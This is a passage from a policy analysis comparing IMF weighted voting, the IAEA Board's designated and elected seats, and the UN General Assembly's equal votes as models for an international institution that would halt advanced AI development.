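The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, bases votes mainly on economic size, whereas Intelsat based them on telephone traffic, a rough measure of how much each country used the satellites. Weighted votes are an obvious offer to a powerful state that would never accept one vote in 191, the number of IMF members. An institution that halts advanced AI could weight votes by national income, as the IMF largely does, or by computing capacity, and the choice would greatly change how votes are distributed.

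### How a member gets its votes

Each IMF member has a *quota*, a sum of money that determines how much it must pay in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. To judge how large a quota should be, the IMF uses a formula with four terms, each of them a country's share of the world total:

Calculated share = (0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R)ᴷ

Y is gross domestic product (GDP), weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. O is openness, the payments a country makes to and receives from the rest of the world. V is variability, how much a country's foreign income and capital flows swing from year to year, which is a rough sign of how likely it is to need a loan. R is its official reserves. K is a "compression factor" of 0.95 that brings large and small shares slightly closer together. The IMF then rescales the results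 to add up to 100%.

A hypothetical country with 2% of world GDP at market rates and 4% by purchasing power has a blended GDP share of 2.8%. If its shares of openness, variability and reserves are 1.5%, 2% and 3%, its overall share before compression is 1.40 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15, or 2.3%. Compression changes little, reducing a ratio of 1,600 to 1 between two countries' shares to about 1,100 to 1.

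The formula guides negotiations about quotas but does not settle them, and actual quotas still reflect decades of bargains. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account, in its quota, plus the same number of *basic votes* as every other member. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Of those votes, 3,007 come from its quota and 1,452 are basic votes. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, of which only 25 come from its quota.

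Basic votes fell from about 11% of the total in the 1940s to about 2% because quotas grew and basic votes did not. A 2008 reform tripled basic votes and fixed their share at about 5.5%. The shares below come from Petróczy's 2025 list of all members' votes and have not changed materially since.

| Member or group | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.14% |
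| China | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| India | 132,596 | 2.63% |
| Netherlands | 88,817 | 1.76% |
| South Korea | 87,279 | 1.73% |
| Ethiopia | 4,459 | 0.09% |
| Malawi | 2,840 | 0.06% |
| Tuvalu | 1,477 | 0.03% |
| The 45 states of sub-Saharan Africa | 233,325 | 4.6% |
| The 96 members with the fewest votes | 271,850 | 5.4% |

Those 96 members are a majority, but together they have about as many votes as Germany. The nine largest members have just over half of all votes and could outvote the other 182.

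### The Executive Board and the American veto

The governors of all 191 members, usually finance ministers or central bankers, normally meet once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors handles most business between meetings. Seven countries, including the United States and China, each have their own director. The rest share directors in groups called *constituencies*, and each group's director must cast all its votes as a single block.

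A member's votes can therefore count towards a decision that it opposes. Ukraine belongs to a constituency in which the Netherlands and Belgium hold more than half the votes. If they support a measure and Ukraine doesn't, Ukraine's votes still count in favour of it. The Netherlands and Belgium gain from this, because a director from either country casts over 5% of the IMF's votes, although each country has less than 2%. Petróczy cites two criticisms of the arrangement from 2006. Leech and Leech found that it gave small European countries excessive influence, and Woods and Lombardi found that most developing countries had a limited voice in their large groups.

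Most decisions, including loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. Some financial matters, such as the interest that borrowers pay, need 70% of all votes. Changes to quotas and amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need 85%, so any member with more than 15% can block them. The United States can do this alone because it has 16.49%, which leaves the other 190 members with 83.51%.

No member except the United States can single-handedly block a decision that requires an 85% majority. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold 14.15% of the votes, just too few to block one. With the five states that joined their BRICS group in 2024 and 2025 (Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia), they hold 16.8%, slightly more than the United States. Non-leading states can therefore also block such a decision, but only if they agree among themselves. Where a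 measure requires a 70% majority, the United States would need at least three allies to block it.

Formal votes are rare at the IMF. The committee of ministers that steers it takes no formal votes and generally works by consensus, according to the IMF (2026). But ministers can still work out from the vote shares whether a proposal would pass, and a minister who knows that it would lose has little reason to hold out for it.

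### How the threshold changes voting power

Petróczy asked how closely members' voting power matches their voting weight, and whether a different threshold would bring the two closer. She calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members at every threshold from 50% to 87%. There are about 3 × 10⁵⁷ possible coalitions, too many to check one by one, so she used software that represents them as a branching diagram and merges the branches that lead to the same result.

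| Member | Power at 50% | Power at 85% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.91% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.91% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.91% | 6.08% |
| Germany | 4.84% | 2.91% | 5.31% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.59% | 2.22% |

Under a simple majority, the United States has about two-fifths more power than its voting weight suggests, and every other large member has a little less than its own weight suggests. If the other members vote at random, those in favour usually hold close to half of the remaining 83.5%, or about 42% of all votes. The United States decides the result when they hold between 33.5% and 50%, which happens roughly three times in four. Japan decides the result only when the combined vote share of the other members in favour falls within a range of 6 percentage points.

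When a measure needs 85% of the votes, the United States can block it alone, but Germany can do so only if members with almost 10% of the votes also refuse. The index figures for 85% do not reflect this difference and seem to make the United States no stronger than Germany. Very few coalitions reach 85%, and nearly all that do would fall short if any one of their large members left. Germany is therefore critical almost as often as the United States.

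Petróczy then measured the gap between weight and power in several ways. The sum of the differences for all members is smallest at a threshold of 58%, where the United States would have 16.94% of the power. A threshold of 60% is best for avoiding treating any single member badly in proportion to its weight, and the largest discrepancy is then about 15%, for Djibouti. Measures of inequality also give 59% or 60% as the best threshold.

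This improvement makes measures harder to pass. About half of all coalitions can pass a measure with a simple majority, but only 26% can at a 58% threshold and only 20% at 60%. A halt institution that chose 60% for inspections would make them harder to order to get a better match in theory. The study is more useful to a small state as a bargaining tool, because negotiators can choose the threshold freely, whereas weights follow from economic data and old agreements and are hard to renegotiate.

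A country's voting weight can also be a poor guide to its power. Dreyer and Schotter (1980, cited in Petróczy) found that a planned change to the IMF's voting shares would reduce the weight of 38 countries but increase their power, so the paradox described in the previous sections can arise in real institutions. Power also depends on alliances. When Aleskerov and colleagues (also cited in Petróczy) accounted for which members tend to side with each other, the Dutch constituency had more power than the United States in decisions requiring an 85% majority.

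### Why the shares are hard to change

The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, but a change needs 85% of the votes, and governments often need their parliaments' consent to pay. If the vote fails or parliaments refuse consent, the old shares remain, which favours the countries that did well in the last negotiation.

In 2010 members agreed to double total quotas and shift about 6 percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. China would become the third-largest member, and the United States would keep its veto and nearly all of its share. The Obama administration supported the change, but Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, which delayed the change in other members' votes for five years even though the United States would lose almost no influence. The reform took effect in January 2016.

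China meanwhile led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened that same month and where it has enough votes to veto major decisions. Two development banks can work side by side, but two halt institutions with different ceilings could not, because companies would move their training runs to the looser one. Disappointing a rising power could therefore damage a halt more than it could damage the IMF.

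The next quota increase also awaits approval from Congress. In December 2023, under the sixteenth general review, members agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which would leave their shares unchanged. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of quotas have consented in writing (IMF, 2025), so the United States can again hold it up alone. In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the consent deadline again, to November 15 (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, IMF, 2026). A month before that date, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking Congress's approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

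The main obstacle has been a disagreement over accounting, not hostility to the IMF. The United States would pay a larger quota but reduce a credit line that it already provides. The Treasury considers this exchange free, but Congress's budget office has counted a cost. Debevoise and Bombassaro, in *The President’s FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*, give this disagreement as the main reason Congress did not act on the previous year's request. The budget office has since lowered its estimate, but House appropriators left the measure out of their next bill too, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank.

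Any change in the shares themselves must wait for the seventeenth review, which should end in 2028. Members had set a deadline of June 2025 for finding possible approaches, including a new formula, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. By April 2025 they had agreed only to write general principles, and a year later the IMF (2026) published eight. Under these principles, shares should better reflect members' places in the world economy, no member's share should change excessively in a single review, and the poorest members should not lose share. The document records disagreement among members about whether the 2008 formula still works, but they have agreed to develop a new one.

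They disagree because the old formula would roughly double China's share and threaten the American veto. Since basic votes dilute everyone's quota, the United States needs about 15.8% of quotas to keep the 15% of votes that its veto requires. It has 17.4% of quotas now, and the old formula would probably put it below 15.8%. Bessent says he too wants a new formula and shares that reflect the world economy, but the United States can block any version that would end its veto.

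A promise to revise a halt institution's votes later is therefore worth little to non-leading states if the states that would lose voting power must consent. A treaty could instead require the weights to be recalculated on fixed dates, with the new weights taking effect unless a large majority objected. Leading states would dislike this, and other states would want it, because the states losing voting power could not block the change by withholding consent.

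### Lenders and borrowers

The best argument for quotas is that lenders would otherwise not lend. Blomberg and Broz, whose 2007 paper Petróczy summarises, treat the IMF as a kind of insurance in which rich countries pay to rescue poor ones. In their model, rich countries provide more money when votes depend on contributions, because contributing then gives them more control over how the IMF uses the money. If borrowers could outvote lenders, they could approve their own loans on easy terms, and the lenders would presumably withhold their money. A poor country might therefore be better off accepting a smaller vote if this means the IMF has money to lend.

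Borrowers answer that they have to live with the IMF's decisions. A government in crisis may have to cut spending or devalue its currency to get a loan, on terms set mostly by countries that are unlikely to need one. The Bretton Woods Project (2026), a British group that monitors the IMF critically, cites a finding by the IMF's own evaluation office that the quality of the IMF's advice differed between rich and poorer members. This is what one would expect if staff paid most attention to the members with the most votes, though it doesn't prove that votes caused the difference.

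The Group of 24, which represents developing countries at the IMF, has said that the failure to shift shares in the last review undermines the IMF's legitimacy. Yet in April 2026 the group called on IMF members to complete that review on time (G-24, 2026). The review would not increase the voting share of the group's members, but it would give the IMF more money of its own to lend.

Rapkin and Strand compared votes with economic data in the early 2000s and found that China, Japan and South Korea had fewer votes than their economies would justify, while developing countries often had more, though still not enough to have much influence. Matching votes more closely to economic size would therefore help China much more than Malawi. A poor state that wants influence needs votes that don't depend on economic size, which means more basic votes or a separate count of members.

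In 2006, Rapkin and Strand proposed a *double majority*, under which a decision would need most of the weighted votes and also most of the members. The nine largest members could no longer pass anything alone, because they would need 87 others, but the 96 smallest members could block any decision with 5.4% of the votes. The IMF already uses a stricter version for treaty amendments, which need three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes. Requiring a second majority only makes measures harder to pass, so an institution that halts advanced AI could use it more safely for relaxing limits than for ordering inspections.

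### Votes by computing capacity

A halt institution could allocate votes as the IMF does, but use AI computing capacity instead of economic data. Suppose the United States has 75% of the world's capacity, China 15% and all other states 10%, and the others always vote together. These shares are round numbers for illustration, but they are close to the research group Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for the AI supercomputers it could identify.

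| Threshold | Who can pass a measure | Power of the US, China and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50%, up to 75% | The US alone | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Above 75%, up to 85% | The US with either of the other two | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The US and China together | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Above 90% | All three together | 33% each |

If decisions required a simple majority of votes, or even two-thirds, the United States could make them alone. With a threshold between 85% and 90%, the institution would work exactly like MIRI's council of two, although every state would formally have a vote. The other states would have a veto only if the threshold were above 90%, and China and the United States would then each have one too, including over inspections of their own data centres.

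The other states would not vote as a bloc, and the results change if they vote separately. We can treat them as ten states with 1% of the votes each.

| Threshold | United States | China | The ten others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 76% | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 11.7% | 38.1% |
| 85% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 49.7% |

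At a threshold of 76%, the United States needs only one of eleven possible partners, so none of them can ask for much in return. At 80%, it needs either China or five of the other ten, which gives the ten considerable influence. At 85%, it needs either China or all ten, and the ten lose almost all their influence because they will seldom all agree. Negotiators for small states would have to bargain over single percentage points, and the best threshold for these states would depend on how many of them there were.

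The outcome also depends on how the institution counts chips. American companies own many data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. If their chips counted for the owner's country, the United States might hold 80% of the votes, China 15% and the other states 5%. The other states acting together could then help the United States pass a measure without China only at thresholds between 80% and 85%. If chips counted where they were located, and companies kept building abroad, the shares might become 65%, 15% and 20%. China's votes would then be useless at thresholds between 80% and 85%. In general, the votes of the smaller of America's two possible partners are useless at thresholds that the United States can reach only with the larger one's help. China and the other states would therefore argue over the counting rules.

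A small number of basic votes would improve the position of the other states. Suppose 193 states joined and shared 5.5% of the votes equally, the IMF's proportion, while the remaining votes followed the 75, 15 and 10 split. The United States would have 70.9%, China 14.2% and the others 14.9%. As a bloc, the others would have slightly more votes than China, and they could affect the outcome at any threshold too high for the United States to meet alone. China would presumably ask for a smaller proportion of basic votes.

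### Whether a halt should reward computing power

Giving states votes for their declared computing power would give them a reason to declare their chips, but a state that planned to cheat would still gain more from hiding them.

However, a state could also gain votes by acquiring more chips. If China doubled its capacity and no other state's changed, the American share would fall from 75% to about 65%. The United States would have to increase its own capacity by 60% to return to 75%. The institution is meant to end a race, but allocating votes this way would give its two main members a new reason to compete for chips. All the additional chips would be available if the halt collapsed.

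Drafters could prevent this by fixing the shares as of a past date, since governments would otherwise buy chips while they negotiated. But fixed shares would make the present lead permanent, which is what non-leading states fear from a halt. They would also give almost nothing to the Netherlands, which has few AI chips of its own.

The defence of IMF quotas also applies poorly to compute-weighted votes. An IMF member gets votes for money that it hands over and other members can borrow, whereas a state would get compute-weighted votes for chips that it keeps. A closer parallel would be to give states votes for the chips they put under international control or give up altogether, measured by performance so that no state could gain influence by handing over obsolete hardware. The United States would probably still have the most votes, but only if it gave up control of its chips, and a middle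 power that gave up most of its chips could overtake a larger power that gave up few.

It might be simpler to leave chips out and use the IMF's existing shares. The United States and China together would then have 22.6% of the votes and non-leading states 77.4%, so the leaders could not run the institution alone. But China would object that with an 85% threshold, only the United States would have a veto. Giving China a veto would require raising the threshold to about 94%, which would also give one to Japan, since it has slightly more votes than China.

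## Designated and elected seats on the atomic energy agency's board

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives every member of its governing board one vote. Powerful states have an advantage in getting onto the board, because more than a third of its seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, which do not have to win an election. An institution that halts advanced AI could similarly reserve seats for the states leading in AI and for those that make chips. It would then not have to negotiate how many votes each state gets.

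### How a state gets a seat

The agency's 180 members meet once a year in a General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors takes most decisions. Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, determines who sits on the board.

The outgoing board first designates the ten states it considers "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a standard that includes producing source materials, chiefly uranium. It then designates the most advanced member in any of the eight regions that has none of the ten. The ten come from five regions, so this adds three states, for a total of 13 designated seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members, nearly all of them by region. The table shows the designated members of 1973, plus China, which joined them in 1984.

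| Region | Designated members | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| North America | United States, Canada | 0 |
| Western Europe | Britain, France, West Germany, Italy | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Soviet Union | 3 |
| Far East | Japan, China | 1 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Shared between several regions | None | 2 |

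Elected members serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Designated members serve for one year, but the board can designate them again every year.

The regional rule therefore gives lasting seats to states outside the top rank. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the board's membership, lists South Africa among the designated members in 1957, 1963 and 1973. South Africa was not a leading nuclear state, but it was the most advanced in Africa and mined uranium. Brazil had Latin America's designated seat in 1957 and 1973, and Argentina had it in 1963. Each time, the other country won an elected seat.

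The board has not always designated the most technologically advanced states. In 1977 it designated Egypt in place of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa clearly had the more advanced programme and was secretly developing nuclear weapons. A majority of the outgoing board decides which states count as "most advanced", and that board includes the states whose seats are in question. In 1969 the United States acknowledged that the board effectively had 11 permanent members, and in 2015 Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

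### Majorities and abstentions

No board member has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and a proposal fails if the vote is tied. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority for a few matters, including the budget, the appointment of the Director General, and reopening a question within four months of a vote on it. A quorum is 24 members.

If all 35 members vote, 18 can pass an ordinary measure, so the 22 elected members could outvote all the designated ones. A measure that requires a two-thirds majority needs 24 votes, two more than the elected members have, and the 13 designated members can block it with one vote to spare. Governments care about this margin. When Spain proposed a larger board in 1985, Belgium defended the plan partly because it preserved a "blocking third", which Belgium thought any reform needed in order to succeed.

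Abstentions do not count toward the two-thirds majority, which can change the result. In March 2009 the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano fell one vote short of two-thirds in the election for Director General, and the board reopened the contest to new candidates, according to The Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head*. That July, Amano received 23 votes, which was enough because one of the 35 members abstained. He would have needed 24 if every member had voted for or against him.

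Any member of the agency, even one without a seat on the board, can call a board meeting on an urgent matter concerning inspectors' access. A similar rule in an institution that halts advanced AI would let Kenya, for example, force the council to discuss a suspicious data centre even in a year when Kenya had no vote.

### Where the design came from

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the United States drafted a statute with seven other countries. In 1955 it sent the draft to 84 states. The draft gave ten of the 16 board seats to the main contributors of technology and nuclear material and left the other six to be filled by election. Israel complained that no other major organisation chose its governing body by such a tortuous method. Burma feared that a few countries would monopolise the board, and India's delegate warned of "a colonial situation" in the atomic age.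 Belgium, then a major uranium producer, answered that the producers deserved seats as a right because the agency could not exist without them.

Twelve states negotiated a compromise in Washington in the first half of 1956. India proposed a list of eight world regions, which the group adopted with small changes. The first board had 23 members: the five most advanced states, five regional leaders, two additional uranium producers, one supplier of technical assistance and ten elected states.

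Eleven of the twelve states that negotiated the criteria received designated seats on the first board. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of four uranium producers that the Statute named to share two seats in turn. All twelve also sat on the commission that chose the first designated members. They took part in the negotiations largely because they had reactors or uranium, so their seats do not prove favouritism. But the outcome suggests that a middle power that wants a lasting seat in a halt institution should try to join the small group that drafts the criteria.

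States outside the group fared worse. In 1956 Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria tried to guarantee two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single region. The proposal failed on a tied vote, according to South Africa's delegation. Some governments still believed they had been informally promised a second seat, but at the first election Egypt won a seat and Morocco did not. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to help Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same session it again elected no African state. As a stopgap, the board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some members called second-class membership.

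### Why the board has stayed at 35

The board grew to 25 members in 1963, 34 in 1973 and 35 in 1984, when China joined. The board unanimously recommended an additional designated seat for China, without discussion, and China took it up at once, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. By 1984, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had spent seven years asking for more elected seats. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that members from these regions waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the board, while members from other regions waited less than six.

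The General Conference finally approved a larger board in 1999, with 18 designated and 25 elected seats. The amendment has still not taken effect because its two conditions have proved very difficult to meet.

Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept the amendment, usually through their parliaments, before it enters into force. By 2025, 68 had accepted it and 120 were needed. The number needed depends on total membership. It rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, about 1.3 a year, while acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, one a year. The amendment may be no closer to entering into force than it was a decade ago.

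The board and the General Conference must also each approve, with 90% of the votes, a list that assigns every member of the agency to a region. If everyone voted, four board members or 19 states in the Conference could block the list. The threshold is so high partly because Arab states did not want others to place Israel in the Middle East group. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some said the existence of one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several.

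States without a region cannot stand for election, which still excludes twelve members. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent three decades trying to join a regional group. In 2025 it threatened to contest a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to get, and the group then admitted it.

Meanwhile, each seat represents more states, because the board included 38% of members in 1957 and includes only 19% today. An institution that halts advanced AI could avoid some of these problems if its original treaty assigned every state to a region and required a fixed number of acceptances for an amendment, so that new members would not raise the number needed. It could also make its council grow automatically with membership, as Spain proposed for the IAEA in 1982.

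### How the board votes on Iran

The board's disputes over Iran show how equal votes work when great powers disagree. In September 2005, the board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects a state's nuclear material. Russia and China abstained. In February 2006, the board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China both in favour. The Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

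| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Find non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2024 | Censure Iran for not cooperating | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Find non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demand an account of enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demand a declaration of uranium stocks and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
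| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Since 2024 Russia and China have voted against every resolution in the table, and each one has passed. They were the only two opponents in June 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. A year later only Burkina Faso joined them, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

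*Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists 19 states that supported the June 2025 resolution. Eight were Western European, only one (Morocco) was African, and none were from the Middle East or South Asia. The Soviet Union had complained in 1961 that the West had an "automatic voting majority". That would have been an exaggeration in 2025, because the eight Western European states, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together cast only 13 of the 19 supporting votes. The other six came from Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Georgia, Morocco and Ukraine.

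Many non-leading states abstained, so they neither sided openly with either camp nor blocked the decision. Abstention would also be valuable in an institution that halts advanced AI, because a small state that feared the United States or China could abstain on an inspection and the inspection could still go ahead.

How the institution counts abstentions can decide whether a resolution passes. Every resolution in the table had a majority of the whole board and more than four-fifths of the votes cast. But if the rule had required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 referral would have passed, and the September 2026 referral would have failed by one vote. A negotiator who agrees to "two-thirds" for inspections should ask whether this means two-thirds of all members or of those who vote.

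Winning the vote did not get inspectors into the sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the June 2025 finding, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). A finding of this kind can help a state justify using force, though the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. The November resolution was mainly meant to renew and adjust the agency's instructions to report on Iran, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran* (2025). Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors had still not returned to those sites in June 2026, when the board demanded access again, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran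 report uranium stocks* (2026).

### Finding a violation and punishing it

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. If the board agrees, it must call on the state to correct the problem and report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment. On the board's recommendation, the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures would have little effect on a state that can run its nuclear programme without the agency's help.

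Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind all UN members, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) describes sanctions as unlikely to follow the September referral, because Russia and China can veto them. Older UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute their validity. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, those sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no veto could stop them.

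The Statute says that the board "shall report" non-compliance but sets no deadline. The board took over four months to report Iran after the 2005 finding and nearly fifteen months after the 2025 finding. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral needed a separate resolution, which gave governments time for diplomacy but gave opponents a second vote to fight. A halt treaty could make the referral automatic after a fixed number of days. This would be especially important for AI, because a secret training run might finish in less time than the board took to report Iran.

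Great powers probably tolerate equal votes on the board because it finds non-compliance but does not control enforcement, so they can lose a vote there and still veto enforcement. They also have less to fear from inspectors, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards. The board has never found any of the five recognised nuclear powers in non-compliance. A halt institution would have to inspect the United States and China above all, so the IAEA's record is weak evidence that they would accept inspections decided by majority vote.

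It is better evidence that a majority can record a finding against the wishes of two great powers. Such a finding matters even without sanctions, because it gives other states a shared basis for restricting trade or withdrawing cooperation. In a halt, the Netherlands could stop servicing a violator's chipmaking machines without waiting for the Security Council.

### Whether MIRI's council resembles the board

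Scher and colleagues write that the two-member council in MIRI's draft "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". They presumably mean the IAEA's board, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty has none. The council and the IAEA's board each oversee a technical staff, appoint a Director-General for a four-year term and deal with suspected violations.

The IAEA board and MIRI's council differ widely in their membership and voting rules. The IAEA's wider membership elects 22 of the 35 board members, approves the budget and confirms the Director General. Other parties to MIRI's agreement could do none of these things. The IAEA board decides most matters by majority, whereas MIRI's council needs both the United States and China to agree.

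The United States supported all seven Iran resolutions in the table, while China opposed five, abstained on one and supported one. Under MIRI's rule, the five that China opposed would have failed, and only the referral of February 2006 would certainly have passed. The 2005 finding would have passed only if the council treated China's abstention as agreement.

MIRI's council therefore looks more like the Security Council, where a single great power can block a decision, but its veto applies earlier. Russia and China could not stop the IAEA's board from declaring that Iran had broken its obligations, though they can veto new sanctions at the Security Council. In MIRI's council, either member could block a challenge inspection before inspectors had collected any evidence. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has elected members and majority votes, so it follows the IAEA much more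 closely.

### Which states are most advanced in AI

A version of Article VI adapted to an AI halt might reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI, "including the production of chips and chipmaking equipment". The added phrase would give the Netherlands a claim to a seat, as the words about source materials did for uranium producers. Each possible criterion would favour different states, and the names below are judgements, not an official ranking.

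| Criterion | States likely to qualify | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | United States, China, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | Whether Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, can hold a seat |
| Computing capacity | United States, China, Japan, United Arab Emirates | Whether chips count for the host or for the owner's country |
| Laboratories | United States, China, Britain, France, Canada | Whether Google DeepMind in London counts as British or American |
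| Regional leadership | India, Brazil, South Africa, Singapore, Russia | Rivals such as the Emirates, Kenya, Australia and Poland |

A plausible top ten might be the United States, China, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and India. This would leave four of the IAEA's regions without a member, so Brazil, South Africa, Russia and Singapore might join as regional leaders. With 22 elected members, the council would have 36 seats. The United States and China would have one vote each, which they would be unlikely to accept without a veto over enforcement.

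India and the United Arab Emirates would have a particularly bitter dispute, because both belong to the Middle East and South Asia. If the Emirates took the tenth place, the region would already be represented, so India would receive no regional seat and, despite being the world's most populous country, would have to stand for election. The drafters could avoid this by giving each region a designated seat in addition to the top ten, or by letting close rivals alternate, as Brazil and Argentina did.

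Of the places without a seat, Taiwan has the strongest technical claim to one. Its government sat on the IAEA board in 1963 as the representative of China, but the agency, like the UN, has since given China's seat to Beijing. A membership criterion based on chips would therefore draw attention to Taiwan's exclusion but would not end it.

The IAEA has repeatedly tried to replace the vague phrase "most advanced" with something measurable. In 1988 a working group compared six ways to distribute seats, including by population, nuclear power, research and financial contributions, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. Another group, formed in 1995, largely agreed on a list of indicators but not on how much weight to give each.

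The weights are hard to settle because a small change in them can decide which country gets a lasting seat, and no technical argument can show which weighting is right. In an invented example, the Emirates score 8 for computing capacity and 3 for research, while India scores 4 and 6. If both criteria count equally, the Emirates win the seat by 5.5 to 5, but raising the weight of research from 50% to 60% gives it to India by 5.2 to 5.

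Computing capacity would be the easiest criterion to check. Scher and colleagues would have every party register the chips in its larger clusters and update the register at least every 90 days, so the institution would already have the figures. But a state near the cutoff would have a reason to acquire more chips. The incentive would be weaker than if votes depended directly on computing capacity, because a state safely in the top ten would gain nothing from doubling its supply.

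Laboratories are a worse criterion for seats. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power, so rewarding states that are good at it makes some sense. A halt institution that reserved seats for the states with the best frontier laboratories would reward the work it was trying to stop and give those states a reason to keep their research teams together. After ten years of a successful halt, it would also be unclear what being advanced in AI meant.

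Chipmaking and verification expertise would be safer grounds for a designated seat, since the halt would need both throughout. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would qualify easily. Poor states would still depend on regional and elected seats, but a state that trained good inspectors could earn a designated seat without building more powerful AI.

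## One state, one vote in the United Nations General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one equal vote on every question, whereas an IAEA member may wait years for a seat on the agency's board. If an institution that halts advanced AI used the General Assembly's rule, non-leading states would have 191 of the 193 votes, far more than in any design so far. They could pass almost anything over the two leading states' objections, but many of those decisions would have little effect without those states' cooperation.

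### The rule and its basis

The UN Charter is based on the "sovereign equality" of its members, the legal principle that no state has authority over another, however large or rich. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant is.

Article 18 of the United Nations Charter (*Chapter IV*) gives each member one vote. Important questions require a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting", and other questions require a simple majority. Members that abstain are not counted as voting.

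| Decision | Majority | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the UN's budget and divide the cost | Two-thirds | Binds every member |
| Elect the ten temporary members of the Security Council | Two-thirds | Final |
| Admit, suspend or expel a member | Two-thirds | Final, but the Security Council must recommend it first |
| Call for action on peace and security | Two-thirds | A recommendation |
| Most other resolutions | Simple majority | A recommendation |

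The Assembly can therefore run the UN's own affairs, but it can seldom bind a state. In March 2022 it demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. Only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, could have made the demand binding.

With equal votes, a state's share of voting power matches its share of the votes. Each member has 1/193 of the power on the Banzhaf index, whatever the threshold, so no state can be in the position of Luxembourg in 1958, whose vote could never change the outcome. The Assembly passes hundreds of resolutions a year, many without a vote, even though its ability to act is close to zero on Coleman's measure, because fewer than two in a million possible coalitions reach two-thirds of the 193 members.

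The Assembly's control over money depends on the states that provide it. For 2025 to 2027, the United States and China together owe about 42% of the UN's regular budget, while the poorest small states owe 0.001% each. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote, but this is a mild penalty for a large contributor, because the UN needs its money more than the contributor needs one of 193 votes.

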